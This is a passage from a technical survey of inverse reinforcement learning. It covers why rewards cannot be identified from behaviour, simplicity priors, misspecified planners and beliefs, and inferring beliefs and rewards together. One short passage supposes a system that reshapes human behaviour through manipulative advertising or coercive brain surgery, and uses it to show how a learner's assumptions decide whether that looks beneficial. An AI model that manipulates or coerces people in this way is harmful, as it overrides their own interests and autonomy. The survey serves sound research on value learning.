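A learner that cannot identify the reward might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, that no such policy exists, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ when the true reward is $R$, and let every reward lie between −1 and 1. Then for any policy $\pi$,

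$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Every policy $\pi$ has regret of at least $M/2$ under some reward, where $M$ is the largest possible regret. Some reward and bad policy produce a regret of $M$. Under that reward, $\pi$ is either at least $M/2$ worse than the best policy or at least $M/2$ better than the bad one. In the second case, reversing the sign of the reward makes the bad policy at least $M/2$ better than $\pi$.

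At the buffet, a guest served the wrong dish loses up to 2. A host who always serves apples risks that full loss. If the host instead tosses a coin to choose the dish, the average loss is 1 whichever dish the guest prefers, and no plan guarantees a smaller average loss.

This is a worst case over all rewards, for a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. It shows that the learner must assume something about the planner, but it does not show that the usual assumptions lead to losses this large.

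### The simplest explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. This rule seems a promising way to reject the perverse cake lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A learner with a simplicity prior can give an explanation of complexity $K$ a weight of $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves its prior probability.

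This prior does not favour sensible explanations. For any policy $\pi$, three degenerate pairs fit perfectly while merely restating the policy:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

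All three degenerate pairs have short programs. The shortest program that outputs a compatible pair can be extended with a few instructions that apply the pair's planner to its reward, which gives $\pi$, and a few more that build one of the degenerate pairs from $\pi$. If these added instructions take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair has a program at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest one for a compatible pair.

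A sensible pair $(p, R)$ also has a counterpart, $(-p, -R)$, which has the opposite reward but produces the same policy. The planner $-p$ reverses the sign of whatever reward it receives and then does what $p$ would do, so the two reversals cancel. The counterpart's length is within $c$ bits of the original's.

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the program "0" and every other pair needs a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions take few bits. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the best action takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

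*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) gives no figure for $c$, however, and only asks that it be "intuitively low enough". With weights of $2^{-K}$, a pair that is 10 bits longer is about a thousand times less probable, and one that is 20 bits longer about a million times. These odds depend only on the difference in length, so 20 bits matter just as much in a description of everything a person would do in every situation, which might run to many millions of bits. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound. That reviewer was judging an earlier draft and still expected the central claim to hold.

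### The unproved half

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the sensible pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they give three informal arguments.

One argument for the conjecture is that human irrationality is intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair of planner and reward function must specify the size of every such effect, but so must the degenerate pairs, since they reproduce the same purchases. Intricate behaviour therefore makes every compatible pair long, which does not by itself support a conjecture about the difference in their lengths.

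Their argument from disagreement addresses that difference more directly. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. In a 1974 study of the paradox, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy alone does not show whose judgement to use, so a program may need extra bits to specify one particular sensible pair.

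They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. They call this indicative, though not a proof.

The sensible pair may still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If brains store something like a reward and run a procedure that pursues it, the shortest program for human behaviour may contain both parts, and the sensible pair would then be as short as any other. If behaviour comes from many mechanisms with no such division, an observer has to add the division, which takes extra bits. The conjecture therefore depends on how people work, which cannot be determined from complexity theory.

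The argument may also prove too much, because the same reasoning would suggest that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, and few physicists draw that conclusion. A complete history of the universe could come from simple laws acting on an initial state, or from an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists every event. That law can generate its list by running the shortest program for the history, so it can be barely longer than that program.

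The comparison holds for the degenerate pairs but fails for the negated pair. Someone who reverses two signs in a physical theory, so that they cancel, gets the same predictions and loses nothing. A negated pair also makes the same predictions about the guest, but a learner that adopts its reward will serve cake. The few bits that separate it from the original pair are therefore a weak basis for choosing between them. For simple planners there may be no difference, because a program that minimises a list of costs is as short as one that maximises a list of rewards.

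Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity and find that they do not help. One such measure penalises long running times. The greedy planner seems to need to run the policy for every action it compares, but a planner that receives the reward as a program can detect that the program is only a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy once. The habit pair is also fast, because its planner ignores the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity does not exclude the habit pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the two greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that acts habitually in some states and greedily in the others.

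### Is there a reward to find?

Splitting an agent into a planner and a reward is an assumption. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post that preceded the fuller paper, describes a machine that can press two buttons. The machine presses the first button until an outside observer presses a third button, X, and then it switches to the second. Each further press of X makes it switch again, and after many turns it shuts off.

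That is the machine's whole algorithm, so there is nothing left to observe. Yet we can still say that it wants to press the first button and X makes it malfunction, that X changes what it wants, or that it wants to press whichever button X has selected.

For people, the choice between such descriptions can matter a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a system that can change human behaviour by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. If the learner assumes that people remain rational, it concludes that their preferences have changed and that the system has done well to satisfy the new ones. If it assumes that the reward has stayed the same, it concludes that the system has made people act against their own interests. Both descriptions fit the policy, which covers what people do before and after the intervention.

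### What people assume about each other

People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that, because their theorem also applies to human observers, those observers must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. An example would be that people do not systematically choose what they like least. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, asks whether machine learning could find the biases and the reward together, and answers, "Not without more assumptions."

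Observers who agree share assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong. They are also only partly shared, since cultures and individuals disagree. Still, this reply makes the theorem much less bleak. Merely assuming that the planner doesn't reverse the reward would rule out the cake lover, though not the person who eats apples out of habit.

Evidence from inside the expert might help a learner infer what the expert wants, since even perfect knowledge of a policy leaves some things about the person unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want him to win so that he will like her. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Alice calls Bob's bet, but the call alone does not show which outcome she wants.

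If Alice estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are below one half, she wants to lose. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell which she wants, if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. Brains have no labels, so the observer would first have to work out what each part of her brain represents.

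### Which wrong planners do no harm

In practice, the behavioural model a learner picks is at least a little wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the three standard models allow.

Suppose the learner assumes planner $f$ while the expert uses planner $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $R_H$ that would produce this policy under $f$, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Assuming the wrong planner is harmless if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

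They prove that, if $f$ would give the learner an equivalent reward when it was correct, then the harmless planners are exactly those of the form

$$g(R) = f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. The expert must act just as the assumed planner would act for an equivalent reward. A wrong $\beta$ is harmless for this reason, since it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

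| The learner assumes | It finds the right optimal policies if the expert | It finds the right order of all policies if the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes every action sometimes, and takes the optimal ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | Acts like a maximum-entropy expert whose reward has the same optimal policies | Is a maximum-entropy expert, with any $\alpha$ |
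| Optimality | Is optimal and sometimes takes every optimal action | Does so in a task with one state and two actions |

In the two noisy models, a learner can be wrong about the expert's noise level and still infer the correct order of all policies. This holds even if the noise level varies with the reward, so that the expert is more careful when it cares more. Any other error in these models can make the inferred order wrong.

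The weaker standard is much easier for a Boltzmann learner to meet. A diner might choose among three dishes worth 10, 9 and −100 to them, taking the best dish nine times in ten and otherwise picking one of the other two at random. The learner is wrong about the noise but still identifies the favourite. However, it wrongly concludes that the dishes worth 9 and −100 are equally good, because the diner takes each of them 5 per cent of the time.

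A maximum-entropy expert can mislead the same learner even about which option is best. Suppose a tram goes straight to a museum, for a reward of 1. A bus gives no reward and stops at a square, where either of two lanes leads to the museum in one step, for a reward of 1. There are no further choices after the museum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tram is worth 1 and the bus 0.9. But at $\alpha = 1$ the expert also values choosing a lane at random, which raises the bus's value to the expert to $0.9 \times (1 + \log 2) = 1.52$. The expert therefore takes the bus 63 per cent of the time, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bus is the better route.

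Skalse and Abate conclude that a model that assumes optimality is not robust to any misspecification. Under this model, each set of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one set of optimal policies, so if the true planner ever produces a different set of actions, the learner infers a reward with different optimal policies. This lack of robustness is a strong reason to prefer a noisy model. All of these results assume that the learner has the right dynamics and discount factor.

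### Small errors in the policy

Exact equivalence is a demanding standard, and a learner might accept a reward that is nearly right. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate show that a planner which always produces nearly the expected policy leads to nearly the right reward only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Otherwise, policies that differ only slightly could come from very different rewards.

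No continuous behavioural model meets this condition if the learner compares rewards by STARC distance and policies by something like ordinary distance. Both noisy models are continuous, meaning that small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy. In such a model, two rewards can be as far apart as STARC allows and still produce policies that are arbitrarily close. The same problem arises when the learner has the right model but estimates the policy from a finite sample.

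The proof uses rewards close to zero. If an apple is worth 0.001 more than cake to a guest with $\beta = 1$, the guest takes the apple 50.025 per cent of the time, compared with 49.975 per cent if cake is worth 0.001 more. The two rewards rank the dishes in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but an observer would need about 16 million meals to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

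Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards may be unlikely and that setting a minimum size might exclude them, but they prove that a fixed minimum does not solve the problem. If the apple is worth 100.001 and the cake 100, the numbers are large but the guest's behaviour is unchanged. More generally, potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without changing how much its policies differ in value, so a useful restriction would have to apply to those differences.

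The theorem's practical importance depends on how the inferred reward is used. STARC measures loss relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, so a large relative loss can be small in absolute terms. For example, a guest who hardly cares which dish arrives loses little when the host gets it wrong. The error becomes serious if someone rescales the inferred reward, for instance to combine it with other people's rewards, or uses it where the stakes are higher.

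### When irrationality helps

The earlier comparison of experts showed that a noisy expert can reveal more than a flawless one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that experts with many kinds of systematic bias can also reveal more, as long as the learner models the biases correctly. They used simulated experts because experimenters cannot choose a real person's biases and do not know that person's true reward.

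To create the biases, they started from the equation for the value of an optimal expert and changed one part at a time.

| Part of the equation | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism; over- or underestimating how predictable outcomes are |
| Size of rewards | Losses count more than gains, and large amounts count less than in proportion |
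| Sum over time | Only the most intense moment counts |
| Weight of the future | A low discount factor, a short planning horizon, or hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens |

The main experiment used 20 random tasks, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner received 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, had the type and strength of the bias, and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is low when it assigns the true reward a high probability.

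Every bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a rational expert. At 30 steps, the most informative expert was an optimist, followed by one that treated the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then a Boltzmann-rational one with $\beta = 10$. But these comparisons use the best setting for each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The experiment therefore shows that irrationality can help the learner, but not that a typical irrational person's reward is easier to infer.

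A biased expert may respond to differences in reward that a rational one can ignore, so its behaviour can reveal more about the reward. In a small grid with a hole in it, a rational expert always took the detour round the hole to the larger reward. An expert that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller, nearer reward if it was worth anything, so its choice showed whether that reward had any value.

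In a driving simulation, the learner had to infer which of four rewards a driver merging into traffic was pursuing. The driver replanned constantly but looked only a fixed number of steps ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
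| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The first two columns of results come from a Bayesian learner and the last two from an algorithm that looks for a single best-fitting reward. The Bayesian learner learned almost nothing from the driver that planned furthest ahead, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. Its log loss stayed close to $\log 4 = 1.386$, the value for a learner with no data. The most short-sighted driver left the road to overtake when its reward put enough weight on speed. This gave the learner about 0.69 nats of information, roughly the answer to one yes-or-no question. The return was highest at a horizon of five, although the inferred reward was closest to the true one at a different horizon.

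Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as wide as possible. In some tasks with one state and two actions, a learner can infer nothing from a rational expert's policy about which candidate reward is the true one, but can identify it from a Boltzmann-rational expert's exact policy, however many candidates there are.

A learner that gets the bias wrong loses all these advantages. In the random tasks and the driving simulation, Chan and colleagues had a learner assume Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$ while the expert had some other bias. Assuming the wrong model did far more harm than the differences between biases could account for, and in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted expert went to the nearer reward because the other lay beyond its horizon, and the learner inferred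 that the nearer reward was worth about as much as the farther one.

An approximate model often did much better. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength beat one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did a learner that mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern guarantees for every possible reward, because Chan and colleagues measured average performance on particular sets of rewards.

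The simulated learners did not have to discover the type of bias, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue is difficult. Chan and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot's designers would then know something about how the demonstrators plan because they had chosen the bias, but only studies with real people could show how well anyone can keep to it.

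## When the expert's beliefs and discount factor are unknown

An expert can plan well and still act badly if its beliefs are wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of skidding on an icy road. It also cites a classic study in which people's judgements about projectiles came closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newton's laws, because they tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

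The expert's internal model, written $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$, is the dynamics it believes in. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, call it "subjective dynamics". A maximum-entropy expert with this internal model values an action as

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \hat V(s')\right],$$

where $\hat V$ is the smooth log-sum of these action values. The true dynamics $T$ still determine what happens after the expert acts. In this section the learner knows the planner again, but does not know $\hat T$ or $\gamma$.

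### Belief and desire

Suppose Ann and Ben each take an umbrella if the chance they give to rain, multiplied by how much they dislike getting wet, is greater than 1.2, the nuisance of carrying it. Ann expects rain but doesn't much mind getting wet, while Ben thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of rain | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dislike of getting wet | 2 | 9 |
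| Chance times dislike | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The same product once both know the chance is 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Choice once both know the chance is 0.5 | Leaves the umbrella | Takes it |

Until they hear the forecast, nobody can tell them apart by what they carry. Noise in their choices does not help, because for both of them taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by 0.6. If both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, each takes it 65 per cent of the time.

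The discount factor trades off against rewards in a similar way. In the two-state task with the door, going was worth 9 to an expert with a discount factor of 0.9, and staying for one step was worth 8.2. A less patient expert, with a discount factor of 0.5, has the same values for both actions if the reward for staying is 3.7 instead of 0.1 and the reward for each step in B is 9 instead of 1.

The two experts act differently if the door opens onto a corridor that takes one extra step to cross and gives no reward. Going is then worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ to the patient expert, who still goes. The impatient expert stays in A, because going is worth only $0.25 \times 18 = 4.5$ and staying forever is worth 7.4.

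### Counting the unknowns

These examples are not special. When the learner knew the dynamics and the discount factor, it could choose any function $W$ of the state and calculate a reward that fitted the expert's policy. The same formula works with any internal model and any discount factor:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + W(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s').$$

So for any beliefs and discount factor, some reward explains the policy perfectly. Setting $W = 0$ gives a myopic reward, and its formula contains neither the beliefs nor the discount factor. Without some restriction on the reward, an observer can therefore infer nothing about the expert's beliefs or discount factor from its policy.

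The task with 10 states and 3 actions already had 30 unknown rewards. The internal model assigns ten probabilities to each of the 30 pairs of state and action. Each set of ten must sum to 1, which leaves $30 \times 9 = 270$ free numbers. With the discount factor, the total is

$$30 + 270 + 1 = 301$$

unknowns, but the policy still supplies only 20 numbers. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the 30 rewards become 300 and the total rises to 571.

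Rawat and Rust use a different formula in their survey, $1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This gives a total of 321, which includes all 300 transition probabilities, although 30 of them follow from the others, but only 20 of the 30 rewards. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion, because either total is at least fifteen times what the policy supplies.

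### Rational expectations

Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate the beliefs from records of what followed each action. This removes 270 of these unknowns and leaves 31.

Treating the discount factor as known leaves 30. Fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state leaves 20, the same as the number of free probabilities in the policy. The learner can now solve for the rest. Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$. For a maximum-entropy expert,

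$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \alpha \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\, V(s').$$

With ten states, this gives ten linear equations for the ten values $V(s)$. The learner solves them and calculates the reward of every other action from its probability. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor rewards is "far from innocuous". If the anchor rewards are wrong, the model can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions about new situations.

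The learner can sometimes identify the discount factor from behaviour instead of assuming it. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that this is possible given rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. Suppose a traveller finds two train journeys equally pleasant, and the learner knows how much more the traveller values one destination than the other. The more heavily the traveller discounts the arrival, the less often they will choose the train to the better destination.

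Assuming rational expectations can mislead the learner when the expert's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the true chance of rain was 0.5 all along, and the learner assumes that Ann and Ben knew this. From how often they take umbrellas, it infers that each has a dislike of 3.6, since $0.5 \times 3.6 = 1.8$. That value reproduces their present behaviour exactly.

Now suppose both start to follow an accurate forecast. On a day with a 0.4 chance of rain, the learner calculates $0.4 \times 3.6 = 1.44$ and expects both to take umbrellas, but Ann leaves hers at home. On a day with a 0.2 chance, it expects both to leave their umbrellas at home, but Ben takes his. The same assumption led the learner to overestimate Ann's dislike of rain and underestimate Ben's.

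Another option is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs, as economists have done with professional tennis servers. Jarrett and colleagues' framework generalises this choice by dividing the expert's features into those the learner fixes in advance and those it infers from behaviour. A learner may fix the beliefs in one study and the reward in another, but Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means it has to fix something. Few methods for inferring rewards leave beliefs open. In Jarrett and colleagues' table of the main classes of methods, only 7 of 55 cited works fall into classes that allow for subjective dynamics.

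### When a small error matters

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes different dynamics from the ones the expert plans with, it can infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies, however small the difference. There is therefore no general guarantee for the learner even when the expert's beliefs are nearly right, as people's often are. The same holds if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. These theorems cover all three standard behavioural models.

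The error in the reward can also be very large. Skalse and Abate show that in either case the error cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 on the STARC scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards 0.5 apart point in directions 60 degrees apart after standardisation.

The two pedestrians whose rewards for stepping into the bike lane both averaged −10 can show how a small error does this, if the second one's rewards are more extreme. Suppose both believe the chance of a collision is 20 per cent when it is really 21 per cent.

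| | Cautious pedestrian | Thrill-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering the lane safely | 0 | −1,000 |
| Reward for a collision | −50 | 3,950 |
| Average at a 20 per cent chance | −10 | −10 |
| Average at a 21 per cent chance | −10.5 | 39.5 |

As before, they make the same choices and both avoid the lane. Given the true chance, the cautious pedestrian would still do best to avoid it, but the thrill-seeker would do better to step in. A learner that infers one reward from their shared behaviour must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

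Skalse and Abate's proof has the same structure. When the expert's beliefs differ from the dynamics used to judge the inferred reward, two rewards can produce the same behaviour but be almost 1 apart on the STARC scale, so any reward the learner picks must be at least almost 0.5 from one of them. If the dynamics used to judge the reward match the expert's beliefs, the learner's own dynamics must be wrong, and rewards that are indistinguishable under its model can then be almost 1 apart.

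The discount factor causes a similar problem with rewards that resemble a loan. In the two-state task, compare the original expert with a borrower who gets 900 for going through the door and then pays 99 at every step in B. At a discount factor of 0.9, going is worth 9 to both:

$$900 - 0.9 \times \frac{99}{1-0.9} = 9.$$

At a discount factor of 0.91, going through the door is worth 10.1 under the original reward but −101 under the borrower's, so someone only slightly more patient than the borrower would refuse the loan. A learner that sees both experts go through the door cannot tell which one a more patient adviser should stop.

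The thrill-seeker and the borrower have peculiar rewards, but Skalse and Abate argue that the theorems do not depend on peculiar experts, because every true reward, however ordinary, has a counterpart of this kind that the learner cannot distinguish from it. The counterpart may still be peculiar. In both examples, large rewards almost cancel, and if the error in the belief or discount factor were half as large, the rewards would have to be about twice as large to produce the same reversal. The theorems do not measure how likely a bad inference is, and a learner whose prior makes such near-cancellations improbable would be in less danger than the worst case suggests.

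Restricting the form of the reward may also help. Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong dynamics rely on redistributing reward over next states, which is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and action. They note that the theorems may then no longer apply.

The restriction does not always remove the danger, as we can see in the street example. The pedestrians' rewards could be attached to being in the lane square and to lying in the road, so that they arrive one step later and depend only on the state. These two situations would still occur only as alternative outcomes of the same kind of step, so the thrill-seeker's rewards would still cancel at 20 per cent but not at 21. The restriction also does not change the loan example, since the loan's payments already depend only on the state and action. For the discount factor, Skalse and Abate give the example of a much tighter restriction,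 in which only one transition carries any reward.

### A limit on the loss

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on how much a mismatch can reduce the learner's performance, which at first seems to contradict these theorems. Its example is a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in another car with different technical characteristics. The expert is optimal in its own car, with dynamics $T^E$. The learner drives a car with dynamics $T^L$, does not know $T^E$, and tries to visit each state as often as the expert did. The reward depends only on the state.

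Let $\pi_1$ be the policy the learner would have acquired from an expert in a car like its own, and $\pi_2$ the policy it acquires from the mismatched expert. Viano and colleagues prove that, under the true reward and in the learner's car,

$$|J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)| \le \frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left|T^L(s' \mid s,a) - T^E(s' \mid s,a)\right|.$$

Here $|R|_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the mismatch. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a mismatch of 0.1. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is then

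$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.01} \times 0.1 = 9.$$

If no reward is negative, every policy in this task is worth between 0 and 10, so a bound of 9 rules out very little. The mismatch would have to be about 0.011 to guarantee a loss of at most 1. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so a more careful proof could not improve the formula in general.

Still, the bound falls to zero as the mismatch does, whereas Skalse and Abate's worst-case error remains above zero. The two results are compatible because Viano and colleagues bound the value that one imitating policy loses, in units of the true reward, while the STARC distance compares rewards across all policies, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. As with matching feature counts, a learner can imitate the expert well without inferring the right reward.

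Viano and colleagues also fix the size of the largest reward, while Skalse and Abate take the worst case over rewards of every size. The difference between a 20 and a 21 per cent chance of collision is a mismatch of 0.02. For this mismatch, the formula gives a possible loss of 90 for the cautious pedestrian and 7,110 for the thrill-seeker. The bound therefore easily allows the kind of reversal in the example.

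The expert in the other car, however, has no false beliefs and plans correctly for the car it is driving. A mistaken expert would drive the learner's car with a plan meant for another. In the same paper, Viano and colleagues prove a lemma that comes closer to this case. For a fixed reward, a small change in the dynamics a maximum-entropy expert plans with causes only a small change in its policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$, three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a mismatch of 0.001, the changes in the action probabilities in any state add up to at most 0.38, out of a possible 2.

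A slightly mistaken expert therefore acts almost like a well-informed expert with the same reward. But it may also act exactly like a well-informed expert with a very different reward, so a small error about the expert's beliefs can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

Mismatched dynamics can also make the learner's task impossible as stated, because its car may be unable to visit states as often as the expert's did. Viano and colleagues give an exact test for this. They also propose a learner that plans against an imaginary opponent that can alter the dynamics within set limits. In their experiments, it performed more stably under mismatched dynamics than the standard maximum-entropy learner.

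### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

If the learner does not know the expert's beliefs, it can put them into Bayes' rule along with the reward:

$$P(R, \hat T, \gamma \mid D) \propto P(R, \hat T, \gamma) \prod_t \pi_{R,\hat T,\gamma}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The true dynamics still generate the next states, so their probabilities drop out as before. The likelihood now depends on what the expert believed would happen, whether or not it happened.

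In the umbrella example, suppose the learner considers two possible beliefs, 0.2 and 0.9, and two possible levels of dislike, 2 and 9. It gives the four combinations equal probability, assumes $\beta = 1$, and then sees someone take an umbrella.

| Believed chance | Dislike | Probability of taking the umbrella | Posterior after one umbrella | Posterior after a long record at 65 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
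| 0.2 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.999 | 0.38 | 0 |

With enough observations, the learner becomes certain that the person either thinks rain is likely or strongly dislikes it, but not both. It never learns which is true. If it initially assigned Ann's combination nine times the probability of Ben's, it would still do so after a thousand days.

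Observing a single day when we know the person believes a forecast of 0.5 is more useful. Someone like Ann would leave the umbrella at home 55 per cent of the time, and someone like Ben less than 4 per cent. If the person leaves it at home, the odds that they are like Ann rather than Ben rise by a factor of about 15.

Beliefs can concern the present state as well as the dynamics. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and belief history from their actions. It then assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly, so the observer has to infer only the goal and the sequence of states. Its algorithm lists every combination of goal and starting state, and multiplies the weight of each by the probability of each new action given that combination. The same procedure produced the umbrella table. It works well for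 short lists, but the number of combinations grows quickly when the beliefs are a full set of dynamics.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies joint inference to foraging, to work out what an agent thinks from how it looks for food. The same line of work later included a firefly task in which some variables are latent. An expert that can't see everything has to keep estimating what it can't see, and its internal model affects how it updates this estimate. The learner therefore has to track beliefs that change during the task. More data about the same choices still wouldn't solve the umbrella problem unless something made the beliefs vary separately from the desires.

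A person's patience may not fit any single discount factor. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 with 7.5 and choose the 10. Offered 10 in five days or 15 in six days, they compare 1.67 with 2.14 and choose the 15.

With a constant discount factor $\gamma$, the choice today requires $\gamma$ to be below two thirds, and the choice about next week requires it to be above two thirds. A learner that assumes a single discount factor must attribute one of the choices to noise or conclude that the person's reward has changed. *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) analyses inverse reinforcement learning for experts with approximately hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate cite a large body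 of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant factor, but their theorems do not cover it.

Sometimes the learner can change the expert's beliefs. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had a robot help a person collect the items on a shopping list that only the person knew. Neither partner could pick up everything, and neither knew at first what the other could do. The robot tracked the person's belief about its abilities as a count of the successes and failures the person had seen, and earned an extra reward for making that belief accurate. It could deliberately attempt something it couldn't do, to show the person that it would fail.

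In a study with 28 people, this approach earned higher rewards on the task. It relied on the strong assumptions that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and follow a fixed policy while the robot learns.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy and colleagues avoid most of the trade-off by splitting the problem in two. They first watch the expert do tasks with known rewards and use its actions to estimate its internal model. They then use that model to infer the reward in a new task. Their algorithm could in principle learn the internal model without known rewards, but they found that the model was then usually too difficult to learn correctly.

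In the first stage, the learner looks for an internal model and a set of action values that make the expert's actions probable. Each task has its own action values, but all tasks share one internal model. To keep the values consistent with the model, the learner adds a penalty whenever an action's value differs from the reward plus the discounted future value that the model predicts. Ordinary methods for learning dynamics fit the observed transitions, which show the true dynamics but not what the expert expected.

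One known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs, even with a known reward. If the person is trying to reach a target, the learner can explain any button press by supposing that the person believes every button leads straight to the target. A second target makes that explanation harder to maintain, because the person would have to believe that the same button in the same place leads to both.

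Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal model so that a person may confuse one action with another but can't expect an action to lead anywhere that no real action leads. In their 7-by-7 grid with four actions, this reduces the number of free probabilities from $49 \times 4 \times 48 = 9{,}408$ to $49 \times 4 \times 3 = 588$. The policy for each target supplies 147 numbers, so even all 49 possible targets supply too few for the unrestricted model, while four targets supply as many as the restricted one needs. These counts show why restrictions matter, but having enough numbers does not guarantee that the learner will find the right model.

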